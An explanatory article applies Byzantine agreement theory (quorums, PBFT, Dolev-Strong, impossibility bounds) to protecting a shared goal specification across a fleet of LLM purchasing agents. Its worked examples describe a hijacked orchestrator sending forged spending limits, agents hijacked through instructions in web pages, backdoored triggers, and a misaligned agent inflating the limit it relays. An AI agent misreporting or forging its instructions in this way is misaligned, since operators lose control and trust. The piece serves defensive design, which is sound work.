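# Can Byzantine agreement protect a shared goal specification when some AI agents are compromised?

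## What does it mean to keep a fleet's goal specification intact?

In distributed computing, Byzantine agreement is the problem of getting a group of computers to settle on one value by exchanging messages, even though some of them may be faulty and may lie, fall silent or collude. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, stated the problem for redundant processors that had to share a clock time or a sensor reading. Engineers have since built solutions to it into aircraft electronics and blockchains. More recently, researchers have applied the same theory to AI agents, programs in which a large language model plans steps, calls software tools and writes messages to other agents. Such agents often work in fleets that share a goal specification, a written statement of what they must achieve and what they must not do. The operator is the person or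 organisation entitled to write and change that specification.

Suppose a company runs ten purchasing agents. All ten hold version 7 of a goal specification with two rules: buy only from approved suppliers, and spend at most 10,000 dollars a day per agent. One of the ten is also the orchestrator, which passes the specification and the day's tasks to the other nine. An attacker gains control of the orchestrator and has it send the true text to five agents and tell the other four that version 7 sets the limit at 100,000 dollars. Those four will overspend while following their instructions exactly. Comparing the limits they received may not help the agents. If an agent with the true text hears "100,000" from another agent, it cannot tell whether the orchestrator sent that agent a false limit or that agent is misreporting the limit it received.

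"Intact" can mean at least four things here:

- Authenticity: the operator wrote the text. The 100,000-dollar limit fails this test.
- Consistency: all honest agents hold the same version. The five-four split fails this one.
- Freshness: the text is the operator's current one. The orchestrator could resend version 5, a genuine document that still approves a supplier the operator has since dropped.
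- Conduct: the agents act on the text they hold.

A fleet can easily have one of these properties without another. If the orchestrator sends the false limit to all nine agents, their copies of the specification are consistent but forged. If some agents hold version 5 and others version 7, the copies are inconsistent even though each is authentic. Agreement protocols address consistency directly. They help with authenticity and freshness only where designers attach something to the text, such as a signature or a version number, and they do not address conduct.

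Other safety work takes the specification as given and enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each action an agent proposes against a policy before the action runs. Its threat model assumes that the policy faithfully represents what the user wants, and it excludes policies that would let agents modify the policy. Such a monitor controls what agents do, but the current version of the policy still has to reach it unaltered.

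Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, list "trajectory and goal integrity failure" among seven system-level risks. They say that identifying such a failure requires an explicit protected objective and a boundary beyond which a deviation is unauthorised. In the purchasing fleet, the objective is version 7 and the boundary is the operator's sole right to change it. An agent that picks a poor printer within its limit has made a bad purchase, but this is not a goal integrity failure.

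### How an agent becomes compromised

Even without an attack, training can leave a model with aims that differ from the operator's. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points out that emergent misalignment may never produce a distinct attack event, so a monitor may have no single moment at which to catch it. For example, a purchasing agent might raise the limit whenever it relays the specification, because its training rewarded filled orders more than cheap ones.

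An agent can also take instructions from something it reads, such as a supplier's web page or a message from another agent. The model's weights don't change, and the agent may behave normally again an hour later, but the effect can also last longer. Chu separates attacks that last for one call to the model from those that persist through a session or, through stored memory, into later ones. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) notes that an agent has to read a proposal to check it, so instructions hidden in the proposal reach the checker too. Agents asked to inspect a doctored goal specification are exposed in the same way.

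Finally, someone with access to a model's weights can fine-tune it to behave well until a trigger appears. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, count such backdoors among the things a malicious agent may bring into an open network.

All three cases count as Byzantine faults, because the definition places no condition on causes or motives. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, rank faults by how destructive they are. A fail-stop processor works correctly until it halts for good. One with omission faults follows its protocol but loses some messages. A Byzantine processor can do anything, including follow the protocol perfectly until a lie would be useful, so the definition covers the fine-tuned agent with a trigger even before it does anything wrong. Some of the theory also covers an agent hijacked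 halfway through. Katz (2021), in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*, states his positive results against an adversary who can choose new processors to corrupt while the protocol runs.

The fit is good only for the messages agents send. A misaligned agent might relay version 7 word for word and then buy from a supplier that is not on the list. An agreement protocol could not detect this.

Researchers also disagree about whether an agent that is merely mistaken counts as Byzantine. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) classes as Byzantine any agent that sends unreliable information, including one that follows the protocol and gets the answer wrong, because the other agents cannot tell error from malice. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) instead call a participant honest if it complies with the protocol, however bad its judgement. A fleet with three hijacked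 agents and two mistaken ones therefore contains five Byzantine agents on the broad definition and three on the narrow one. The narrow definition seems better for a goal specification, since relaying a text unaltered takes no judgement, so here an honest agent is one that follows the protocol, even if it is wrong.

### The generals, and the formal problem

The problem was given the name "Byzantine" two years after it was posed. Lamport explained in a later note that he wanted a story for it because he thought Edsger Dijkstra's puzzle about dining philosophers had received far more attention than it deserved. He took the generals from an older puzzle about two commanders with unreliable messengers and made them Albanian, reasoning that Albania was so closed that no Albanian would be around to object. Jack Goldberg reminded him that there were Albanians outside Albania, so Lamport made the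 generals Byzantine instead.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army whose divisions surround a city and whose generals, some of them traitors, must agree on a plan by messenger. The first condition is that all loyal generals decide on the same plan, and the second is that a small number of traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one. Lamport, Shostak and Pease concede that the second condition is hard to formalise, since it requires saying what a bad plan is, and "we do not attempt to do so". They replace it with the narrower question of how one general can reliably send one value to the rest. An operator would probably care most about the second condition, which they set aside.

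The narrower question is now called Byzantine broadcast. One agent, the sender, holds a value, and the protocol must guarantee the following:

- Consistency: all honest agents accept the same value.
- Validity: if the sender is honest, that value is the one it sent.

In Byzantine agreement there is no special sender. Every agent i starts with its own value v_i, and Nayak and Abraham (2019), in *What is Consensus?*, give three conditions:

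- Agreement: no two honest agents decide on different values.
- Validity: if all honest agents start with the same value v, they decide on v.
- Termination: every honest agent eventually decides.

(Broadcast needs a termination condition too. Katz builds it into the definition of the protocol.)

Sending different recipients conflicting versions of what should be the same message, as the orchestrator did, is called equivocation. This attack is what makes the problem hard, and both sets of conditions prevent it from leaving honest agents with different values. If the orchestrator distributes the specification by a correct broadcast protocol, the nine honest agents all accept the same limit. That limit may still be 100,000, because broadcast validity requires nothing when the sender is compromised. Running an agreement protocol on the copies they received doesn't guarantee the right limit either,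 because the honest agents start with different values and the validity condition again doesn't apply. For the agreed text to be the operator's, the sender must be honest or the text must carry some proof of its origin.

Katz shows how to turn each problem into the other. To get broadcast from agreement, the sender sends its value to everyone, and all agents then run agreement on what they received. To get agreement from broadcast, every agent broadcasts its starting value and all take the majority, which for the purchasing fleet means ten broadcasts. The second construction works only while fewer than half the agents are compromised, but agreement is impossible beyond that point anyway. Katz leaves the reason as an exercise. Suppose a protocol must tolerate five compromised agents out of ten, and that five agents start with 10,000, five start with 100,000, and all ten follow the protocol.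 The first five can't rule out that the other five are compromised and only pretending to follow it, so validity forces them to decide on 10,000. By the same reasoning the other five must decide on 100,000, so agreement fails even though no agent is compromised.

### What the guarantees depend on

The fleet has n agents, here 10, and the protocol is built to tolerate up to f compromised agents, here 3 (older papers write m or t for f). The guarantee does not depend on knowing which agents are compromised, and it also holds when fewer than three are. With four, the guarantee no longer holds, although the protocol may still happen to work. Without signed messages, ten is the smallest fleet that can tolerate three compromised agents, since Pease and colleagues proved that n ≥ 3f + 1 is both necessary and sufficient in that case. Before that proof, according to Lamport's note on the 1980 paper,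 people had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

The limit f is a count of compromised agents, not a probability, and it does not depend on agents failing independently. *The Honest Quorum Problem*, by He and Yu, states that Byzantine participants may coordinate and that the model assumes no independence among them. This corrects their earlier paper, *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, which says that classical Byzantine theory assumes independent failures. If f is 3, the guarantee covers three compromised agents working from a joint plan, but a shared cause can compromise a fourth and exceed the limit.

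The guarantees also depend on assumptions about messages. Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives as sent, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. For the fleet, this means that no agent can pose as the orchestrator and nobody can edit traffic between two honest agents. Several attacks that Yang and colleagues survey violate the second condition by rewriting messages in transit, without compromising the agents at either end.

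Detecting an absent message requires some limit on how long a message can take, and here the theory divides networks into three types:

- In a synchronous network, every message arrives within a known time Δ.
- In an asynchronous network, no limit exists.
- In a partially synchronous network, either a limit exists but nobody knows it, or Δ is known but holds only after some unknown moment, the global stabilisation time.

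Dwork and colleagues introduced the partially synchronous type because the other two are unsatisfactory in practice. In an asynchronous network, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if even one processor may crash. In a supposedly synchronous network, designers have to pick Δ, and if they pick it too small, working processors soon count as faulty. Language-model agents seem to face this problem. A purchasing agent that spends twenty minutes on a supplier's website is only slow, but under a ten-minute limit it counts as one of the three faults the fleet can tolerate. Protocols for partial synchrony avoid this problem by separating two guarantees. Honest agents never decide on different values, however late messages arrive, and they reach a decision once the network stabilizes. Until then, the purchasing agents might have to wait for version 8, but no two honest agents would adopt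 different texts as version 8.

### What kind of evidence exists

The theorems are about abstract processes, but they apply fairly well to goal specifications. Dwork and colleagues designed their protocols for an arbitrary set of values, and Katz lets the value be any string of bits, so the proofs still hold when the bits encode a list of suppliers. The proofs do assume that honest participants execute the protocol exactly. Ordinary program code wrapped around a language model can do that, but whether the model can do it unaided has to be tested.

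Most of the experiments are closer to the second arrangement, and they use simpler values. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of agents built on the Qwen3 models exchange proposals until they settled on a whole number between 0 and 50. No agent had a stake in which number they chose. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, used the same range of numbers with fifteen honest agents on a small Llama model, with and without a filter that discards extreme proposals. Jo and Park work with agents that have to produce a joint answer to a task. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* is nearer to the purchasing fleet. He and Yu had panels of agents vote on 500 scenarios of changes to databases, access rights and cloud infrastructure, some of them unsafe.

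I suspect most operators would learn less than they would like from results about agreement on numbers, because agents that disagree about a number can settle on a value in between, which they can't do with specifications.

The midpoint between 10,000 and 100,000 is 55,000, a limit that nobody wrote, and two supplier lists have no midpoint. The experiments differ on whether agreeing on a number like 55,000 counts as success. Berdoz and colleagues accept a final number only if some honest agent started with it. Anand and Pappas accept any number that all the honest agents settle on, so a fleet that drifted to 55,000 would pass. Berdoz and colleagues also forbid equivocation (a Byzantine agent must send everyone the same message in each round), so their results do not cover the orchestrator's attack.

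In He and Yu's *The Honest Quorum Problem*, the policy is a fixed input to the protocol. Each request carries an identifier computed from the system's state, the evidence and the policy, and honest agents do not combine votes on requests whose identifiers differ. Two agents whose policies set different spending limits could not jointly approve a purchase under that rule. The rule does not cover how the agents come to hold the right policy.

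Two broad searches of the preprint literature found no experiment in which agents must agree on a goal specification itself, though a narrower search might find one. This gap is consistent with what specialists report. Anand and Pappas name plans, answers and structured decisions as the next things to test, and Yang and colleagues judge the direct evidence on goal integrity to be thinner than the evidence on how attacks spread between agents or how a few members sway a group's decision.

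## Why must fewer than a third of the agents be compromised?

The one-third bound arises because an agent that hears of conflicting spending limits can't tell whether the orchestrator or a colleague is lying. This problem already occurs in a fleet of three, made up of an orchestrator and two purchasing agents, A and B, any one of which may be compromised. The network is synchronous, every receiver knows who sent each message, and messages are unsigned. The orchestrator must use Byzantine broadcast to send one spending limit to A and B.

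### Three agents cannot tolerate one compromised agent

There are three cases to compare:

- B is compromised. The honest orchestrator sends 10,000 to both agents, and B tells A that it received 100,000. Validity requires A to accept 10,000.
- A is compromised. The honest orchestrator sends 100,000 to both agents, and A tells B that it received 10,000. Validity requires B to accept 100,000.
- The orchestrator is compromised. It sends 10,000 to A and 100,000 to B, and each truthfully tells the other what it received.

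A gets the same messages whether B or the orchestrator is lying, so it has to accept 10,000 in both cases. B can't tell a lying A from a lying orchestrator, so it has to accept 100,000 in both cases. When the orchestrator is the liar, A and B are both honest but accept different limits.

Lamport and colleagues give this argument for generals and then tell the reader to be "very suspicious of such nonrigorous reasoning", because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. The argument is weak on the number of rounds. A and B could question each other and the orchestrator for a hundred rounds, and it isn't obvious that a liar could stay consistent for that long. Pease and colleagues fixed this by constructing, for all three cases, every report that any agent could ever make about any other agent's reports, so their result holds even with unlimited rounds.

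Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, found a shorter route. Take any protocol that supposedly works for three agents, make two copies of each agent's program, and connect the six copies in a ring: orchestrator, A, B, second orchestrator, second A, second B, and back to the start. Every program has the two kinds of neighbour it expects, so it runs normally. Give the first orchestrator the limit 10,000 and the second one 100,000. Nobody would use this ring as a fleet, but each neighbouring pair in it behaves exactly as it would in some real fleet of three:

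- The first orchestrator and the first A see what they would see if B were compromised and were privately running the other four programs. The orchestrator is honest and sent 10,000, so A accepts 10,000.
- The first B and the second orchestrator see what they would see if A were compromised. The orchestrator is honest and sent 100,000, so B accepts 100,000.
- The first A and the first B see what they would see if the orchestrator were compromised. Both are honest, so they accept the same limit.

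These three conclusions contradict each other, so the protocol can't exist. The liar only needs to run copies of the other agents' programs. Unforgeable signatures would block this attack, because a compromised B could not produce a message signed by the orchestrator. Signatures can therefore raise the threshold in a synchronous network.

### From three agents to nine

The same result rules out a fleet of nine that tolerates three compromised agents. If such a fleet had a working protocol, three agents could run it by each simulating three of the nine, with one simulating the orchestrator and two others. A compromised real agent would corrupt at most three simulated ones, which the protocol can tolerate. The honest simulated agents would all accept the same limit, and each honest real agent would adopt the limit its simulated agents accepted. The three real agents would then have a protocol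 that tolerates one compromised agent, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues use this simulation to rule out every fleet with n ≤ 3f.

A fleet of n agents can therefore tolerate at most (n − 1)/3 compromised agents, rounded down. A fleet of ten can tolerate three. If the operator retires one agent, the remaining nine can tolerate only two, the same as a fleet of seven.

Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't help either. The operator might accept honest agents' limits that are within 5,000 dollars of each other and, when the orchestrator is honest, within 5,000 of the limit it sent. Lamport and colleagues prove that this is just as hard as exact agreement, using times of attack instead of dollars. Suppose three agents had a protocol for approximate agreement, and the orchestrator used it to send either 10,000 or 100,000. An agent whose resulting limit was 15,000 or below would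 read it as 10,000, and one whose limit was 95,000 or above would read it as 100,000. An agent with a limit in between would copy its colleague's reading, or choose 10,000 if the colleague was undecided too. An honest agent gets a limit in between only when the orchestrator is lying, and then the colleague is honest. Because two honest agents' limits would be within 5,000 dollars of each other, one couldn't be 15,000 or below while the other was 95,000 or above. The agents would therefore agree exactly, which three agents can't guarantee when one may be compromised.

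### An algorithm for four agents

With a fourth agent, the problem becomes solvable. According to Lamport's note on the generals paper, Shostak devised the four-processor algorithm, and Pease's generalisation of it was "a remarkable tour de force". Lamport and colleagues later described the general version more simply, as the oral-messages algorithm. ("Oral" means unsigned.)

Agreement takes two rounds for an orchestrator and three agents, A, B and C. The orchestrator sends its limit to all three, then each agent tells the other two what it received. Each agent now has three values, one direct and two relayed, and accepts the majority. If there is no majority, it uses a default the designers set in advance.

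In the table below, a compromised orchestrator sends 10,000 to A and B and 100,000 to C. Then an honest orchestrator sends 10,000 to everyone, and a compromised C lies about it.

| Compromised | Honest agent | From the orchestrator | Relayed by colleagues | Accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator | A | 10,000 | 10,000 (B), 100,000 (C) | 10,000 |
| Orchestrator | B | 10,000 | 10,000 (A), 100,000 (C) | 10,000 |
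| Orchestrator | C | 100,000 | 10,000 (A), 10,000 (B) | 10,000 |
| C | A | 10,000 | 10,000 (B), 100,000 (C) | 10,000 |
| C | B | 10,000 | 10,000 (A), 100,000 (C) | 10,000 |

A still can't tell who lied, since its row is the same in both cases, but it no longer needs to. If the orchestrator is compromised, its three recipients are all honest and relay what they received, so they end up with the same three values. If a colleague is compromised, the two accurate copies outvote the one it sent.

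The compromised orchestrator could also have sent 100,000 to two agents and 10,000 to one, and the fleet would then have settled on 100,000. If it had sent three different limits, the agents would have fallen back on the default, which for the generals is to retreat. A purchasing fleet might keep the previous version of its goal specification, but this works only if all honest agents hold the same one.

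With more compromised agents, one round of relaying is not enough, because a compromised agent can relay different values to different agents. The general algorithm is therefore recursive. Each recipient relays the value it received by acting as the sender in a smaller run of the same algorithm, which excludes the original sender. For example, suppose two of seven agents are compromised. If the orchestrator is one of them, only one of the six recipients is compromised. Six agents can tolerate one compromised agent, so all honest recipients end up with the same list of six values. If the orchestrator is honest, four of the six recipients are honest too, so the correct limit has a majority in every honest recipient's list.

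This recursion requires many messages. Four agents send 3 + 6 = 9 messages, and seven send 6 + 30 + 120 = 156. (The formula that Lamport and colleagues print gives 6 and 120 because it counts only the last round.) The purchasing fleet of ten, built to tolerate three compromised agents, would send 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 = 3,609 messages to distribute one specification. Bundling messages reduces their number, and so do better algorithms. Dolev and colleagues (1982) reduced the growth in traffic from exponential to polynomial in f, but their algorithm takes 2f + 3 rounds instead of f + 1.

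### How many rounds and how many connections

No deterministic algorithm can guarantee to finish in fewer than f + 1 rounds. Dolev and Lenzen point out in *Early-Deciding Consensus is Expensive* that this holds even if the faulty agents only crash. The usual intuition is that an agent can crash halfway through sending, so only some of the others get its message. If one agent crashes like this in every round, the survivors may never have the same information. They need a round without a new crash to fix this, and with f crashes, it takes f + 1 rounds to guarantee one. The purchasing fleet therefore needs four rounds. If each round must allow ten minutes for slow agents, agreeing on a new specification takes forty minutes.

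The agents also need enough separate routes to each other. Anand and Pappas restate the exact condition that f must be less than half the network's connectivity, so the connectivity must be at least 2f + 1. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would disconnect the network. If two honest agents can reach each other only through 2f intermediaries, and half of these are compromised, the receiver could get "10,000" along f routes and "100,000" along the other f, and it cannot tell which is correct. With 2f + 1 routes and at most f compromised intermediaries, the correct value arrives along a majority of the routes.

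| f | Smallest fleet | Fewest rounds | Connectivity | Messages, oral-messages algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 3,609 |

The connectivity requirement is probably the easiest to violate by accident. If the nine purchasing agents talk only to the orchestrator, the fleet has a connectivity of 1 and can't tolerate even one compromised agent, however many agents it has. A compromised orchestrator would control everything any agent hears about the others.

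### Why two quorums always share an honest agent

Most practical protocols count votes instead of relaying reports about reports. An agent acts once it has matching votes from a large enough set of agents, called a quorum. With n = 3f + 1 agents, at most f of them compromised, a quorum is 2f + 1 agents. The sizes of any two quorums add up to 4f + 2, but there are only 3f + 1 agents, so at least f + 1 agents belong to both. At most f of those are compromised, so at least one is honest.

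In the purchasing fleet, a quorum is seven agents out of ten, and any two quorums share at least four. Suppose seven agents voted for a new specification with a limit of 12,000 and seven voted for one with a limit of 120,000. At least one honest agent would have voted for both, which the protocol forbids. So the two specifications can't both get a quorum.

The one-third bound also follows from the size of a quorum. In a fleet of n agents, a quorum can't be larger than n − f, because f compromised agents may stay silent and the fleet would then wait forever. Two quorums of n − f agents share at least n − 2f, and this overlap must be larger than f to be sure of containing an honest agent, so n must be larger than 3f. With nine agents and three compromised, a quorum can be at most six, and two quorums of six may have only three agents in common. Those three could all be compromised, and could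 vote for 12,000 with one quorum and for 120,000 with the other.

A quorum of 2f + 1 is right only when n is exactly 3f + 1. If an operator enlarges the fleet to twelve agents but still plans for three compromised ones, a quorum of seven is too small, because two sets of seven may share only two agents. Pease and colleagues gave the general rule in 1980 that any two sets with more than (n + f)/2 members share more than f. The twelve agents therefore need a quorum of eight.

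### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) uses this overlap in a protocol for networks that may delay, lose or reorder messages. The protocol keeps copies of a service identical across several machines by making them all carry out the same requests in the same order. In the purchasing fleet, the requests would be the operator's signed changes to the goal specification. One agent, called the primary, proposes the order, and the orchestrator would naturally fill this role. A view is the period during which a given agent is primary.

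For ten agents with f = 3, a change goes through three phases:

1. Pre-prepare: the orchestrator gives the operator's request a sequence number and sends it to the other nine. An agent accepts it if the signatures are valid and it hasn't already accepted a different request with the same number in this view.
2. Prepare: each agent that accepted the request announces this to all the others. An agent is "prepared" once it holds the orchestrator's proposal and six matching announcements from other agents, which makes seven agents in all.
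3. Commit: each prepared agent sends a commit message to all the others. An agent that has seven matching commits, its own included, installs the change.

The operator waits for four matching replies. At most three agents are compromised, so at least one of the four replies is honest.

The operator has signed two changes, one lowering the limit and one removing a supplier. The orchestrator and two other agents are compromised. The orchestrator equivocates by giving both changes the number 8 and sending the lower limit to four honest agents and the supplier change to the other three. The lower limit can gather seven supporters, four honest and three compromised. The supplier change can gather only six, so no honest agent will be prepared to install it as number 8 in this view.

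The commit phase is needed in case the orchestrator fails. If agents installed a change as soon as they were prepared, one agent might install the lower limit and then lose contact. A new orchestrator, hearing only from agents that weren't prepared, could then assign number 8 to a different change. With the commit phase, an agent installs the change only after receiving seven commits, at least four of which come from honest, prepared agents. A new orchestrator must collect reports from seven agents before it can start. Since there are only ten agents, at least one of those seven reports comes from one of the four honest agents and includes the signed messages that prove it was prepared. The new orchestrator must then propose the lower limit again as number 8. The seven signed commits form a quorum certificate, which is a set of signatures on one value large enough to prove that the protocol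 accepted it.

Agents replace an orchestrator that takes too long. An agent starts a timer when it receives a valid request, and if the timer runs out before the request goes through, it calls for the next view. The orchestrator role then passes to the next agent in numerical order, so three compromised agents can hold it for at most three views in a row. They can't remove an honest orchestrator by themselves, because a change of view requires calls from at least four agents. The waiting time doubles after each failed view, which gives a slow network more time to deliver messages.

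When nothing goes wrong, a change takes 9 + 81 + 90 = 180 messages between the ten agents, compared with 3,609 for the oral-messages algorithm. It also takes only three phases, fewer than the lower bound of four rounds, because that bound concerns the worst case. Several compromised orchestrators in a row would add many more rounds. Castro and Liskov tested the protocol on a replicated file system, which ran only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one.

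Two of Castro and Liskov's conditions need some care with language-model agents. Every copy of the service must be deterministic, so that the same requests in the same order produce the same state. Replacing version 7 of a text with version 8 meets this condition, but asking a model to merge two sets of instructions may not. Castro and Liskov also assume that machines fail independently, and recommend giving each machine different software, passwords and administrators. The overlap argument doesn't need that assumption, but more than f machines are less likely to fail if their failures are independent.

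### Why signatures don't help when messages may be late

Castro and Liskov's protocol uses signatures but still needs 3f + 1 agents to tolerate f compromised ones. *Granular Synchrony* (2024), a paper on network timing models, explains that in a synchronous network, signatures allow agreement as long as fewer than half the agents are compromised. This advantage disappears under partial synchrony, where Dwork and colleagues proved that 3f agents are too few even if nobody can forge a signature.

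Their proof also compares three cases. Divide nine agents into three groups of three, called East, Centre and West, and suppose that a protocol tolerates any three compromised agents:

- West has crashed, and the other six agents start with 10,000. They can't wait for West forever, so they decide on 10,000 within some time, say an hour.
- East has crashed, and the other six start with 100,000. They decide on 100,000, again within an hour.
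- Nobody has crashed. East starts with 10,000 and West with 100,000, but messages between them take two hours. All three agents in Centre are compromised. They treat East as if they had started with 10,000 and West as if they had started with 100,000.

In the last case, during the first hour East receives exactly the messages it would receive if West had crashed, so it decides on 10,000. West decides on 100,000 for the same reason, so the six honest agents are split three against three.

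The agents in Centre signed contradictory statements with their own keys, so they didn't need to forge anything. East and West could prove this by comparing the statements they received, but their messages to each other arrive an hour too late. Neither group can simply wait for the other, because a silent group may have crashed for good. In a synchronous network, East would know that West was faulty if it stayed silent past the time limit, but here West's messages may only be delayed.

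Trusted hardware doesn't necessarily remove the one-third limit. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose code the machine's owner can't alter. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a blog on the theory of distributed computing, shows that the limit still holds when every agent runs inside such an environment, if the environment has no permanent storage. An attacker can let an agent vote for one specification, restore the agent from a snapshot taken before the vote, and have it vote for another, all without changing its code. This seems a realistic concern for AI agents, whose memory is often a file that someone can restore.

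### What no protocol can promise about finishing

Under partial synchrony, messages eventually start arriving on time. An asynchronous network lacks that guarantee, and *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic protocol in such a network can guarantee a decision if a single agent may crash, even if no agent lies and every message eventually arrives.

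The proof first shows that for some starting values, the outcome depends on the order in which messages arrive. Suppose the ten purchasing agents must decide between limits of 10,000 and 100,000. If they all start with the same limit, validity requires them to choose it. We can get from ten agents starting with 10,000 to ten starting with 100,000 by changing one agent's value at a time. If the starting values always determined the outcome, one of these changes would flip it. But the agent whose value changed might crash before sending anything. The other nine couldn't then tell whether its value had changed and would have to reach the same decision either way, so the starting values can't always determine the outcome.

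The second part shows that the outcome can stay undecided. For any message waiting to be delivered, some order of events ends with its delivery and still leaves both outcomes possible. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every message arrives and every agent keeps working, but no agent decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow this, because it means the agents can't wait for any particular agent.

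This result rules out a guarantee of finishing. It doesn't mean that a fleet will split, or that it will usually fail to decide, since a run goes on forever only if messages arrive in an extremely unlucky order. Fischer and colleagues suggest either assuming something about timing or accepting a protocol that finishes with probability 1, which randomised protocols can do. Castro and Liskov's protocol relies on a timing assumption, and is guaranteed to finish only if message delays don't keep outgrowing its doubling timeouts.

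### What can happen above a third

The one-third results show that if f is at least n/3, every protocol has some adversary that defeats it, though other adversaries may fail. In the nine-agent proof, the adversary has three agents that keep up two consistent stories and a network that delays honest messages for long enough. An agent hijacked by a supplier's web page does much less if it only repeats the same false limit to everyone.

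The four-agent algorithm tolerates one compromised agent. If two are compromised, the outcome depends on what they send. Suppose the orchestrator honestly sends a limit of 10,000, but B and C are compromised. If both tell A that they received 100,000, A has two votes for the false limit and one for the true one, so it accepts 100,000. If B says 50,000 and C says 100,000, A has no majority and falls back on the default. If B lies but C happens to relay the true limit, A accepts 10,000. In these cases, A accepts a forged limit only when B and C coordinate their lies.

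Anand and Pappas make the same point about their own experiments, in which agreement sometimes survived with more than a third of the agents compromised. They note that the bound means a strong enough adversary may exist, while theirs only pushed towards extreme values. If a fleet of ten agents has kept agreeing with four compromised, that shows how those four have behaved so far. The fleet could still split if they started to coordinate.

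## What do signed messages change, and what do they cost?

In the fleet of three, A couldn't tell whether the orchestrator or B was lying, because B could invent any report about what the orchestrator had sent. Digital signatures prevent B from doing this. Each agent signs its messages with a private key, and all the agents know the matching public keys, so they can check who signed each message. If anyone changes even one digit of a signed message, the check fails.

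Suppose the orchestrator signs the limit, and A and B forward the signed message instead of reporting what it said. An honest orchestrator signs only 10,000, so a compromised B has no signed 100,000 to show, and A accepts 10,000. If a compromised orchestrator signs 10,000 for A and 100,000 for B, the two agents exchange these messages and each ends up with both. Each can see that the orchestrator lied, so both fall back on the default, and either can prove the lie to anyone who knows the orchestrator's public key. Three agents can therefore tolerate one compromised agent, which is impossible without signatures.

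B can still refuse to forward anything, but A has its own copy. More generally, according to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), a Byzantine process that has to show its work can essentially fail only by omission, because honest processes can discard anything obviously bogus.

### The Dolev-Strong protocol

With more compromised agents, a single exchange isn't enough. One of them could hold back a second signed limit and show it to one honest agent at the last moment, leaving that agent no time to warn the others. Lamport and colleagues had a signed algorithm that prevented this, but its traffic grew exponentially. Dolev and Strong, in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, reduced the growth to polynomial, and they published their best-known version in 1983. It works as follows:

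1. In round 1, the orchestrator signs the limit and sends it to everyone.
2. An agent that receives a new limit in round r checks that it carries valid signatures from at least r different agents, including the orchestrator. If so, the agent records the limit, adds its own signature and sends the result to everyone in the next round. Otherwise it ignores the message.
3. After round f + 1, an agent that has recorded exactly one limit adopts it. An agent that has recorded none, or more than one, uses the default.

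Suppose that f is 3 in the purchasing fleet of ten, and that the orchestrator and two other agents, X and Y, are compromised. The orchestrator signs two limits, 10,000 and 100,000, and the three try to split the seven honest agents, A to G, by revealing the second limit as late as they can.

| Round | What the compromised agents do | What the honest agents do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The orchestrator sends a signed 10,000 to A–G and a signed 100,000 to X only | All seven record 10,000 |
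| 2 | X adds its signature to 100,000 and passes it to Y | All seven forward 10,000 with two signatures |
| 3 | Y adds its signature and sends 100,000, now with three signatures, to A only | A records 100,000 as well |
| 4 | Nothing | A sends everyone 100,000 with four signatures, and B–G record it |

All seven now hold two limits, so they all use the default. If the protocol had stopped after round 3, A would have used the default while the other six adopted 10,000.

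Y can't gain anything by waiting until round 4, because it would then need four signatures and the attackers have only three keys. The fourth signature would have to come from an honest agent, which would have sent the limit to everyone when it signed. The required number of signatures grows each round because, if one were always enough, Y could show A the orchestrator's 100,000 in round 4, and A would have no round left in which to forward it. *A Formally Verified Protocol for Log Replication with Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020) gives the same intuition for the f + 1 rounds: an honest agent that accepts a new value needs one more round to show it to the others, and all it can add is its own signature.

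If the orchestrator is honest, it signs only one limit. Nobody else can start a chain of signatures for a different limit, so every honest agent adopts the right one. Ten agents then send 9 + 81 = 90 messages, compared with 3,609 for the oral-messages algorithm. A lying orchestrator can't increase the traffic much, because an honest agent needs to forward at most two signed limits, which are enough to prove that the orchestrator lied.

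### Broadcast tolerates more than agreement

This argument doesn't require most agents to be honest. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) states the theorem for any number of compromised agents below n. If eight of the ten agents are compromised, the protocol needs nine rounds, and the two honest agents still adopt the same limit.

This applies only to broadcast. Agreement on the agents' own starting values requires f < n/2 even with signatures, as *Sublinear Message Bounds of Authenticated Implicit Byzantine Agreement* (2023) notes. In the earlier example of five agents starting with 10,000 and five with 100,000, all ten would have signed their starting values truthfully. A signature proves that an agent put forward 100,000, but the agents still can't tell which five to believe.

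For a fleet of ten, the largest numbers of compromised agents are:

| Problem and network | Without signatures | With signatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcast, synchronous | 3 | 9 |
| Agreement, synchronous | 3 | 4 |
| Agreement, partially synchronous | 3 | 3 |

(With nine compromised, only one honest agent is left, and it can't disagree with itself.)

Both improvements depend on messages arriving on time. In the example, if A's message with four signatures reached B after round 4 ended, B would adopt 10,000 while A used the default. An operator who wants the higher tolerance therefore has to set a time limit that honest agents never miss. That seems hard if a language model has to finish a task before its agent can reply, and much easier if a separate program handles the protocol.

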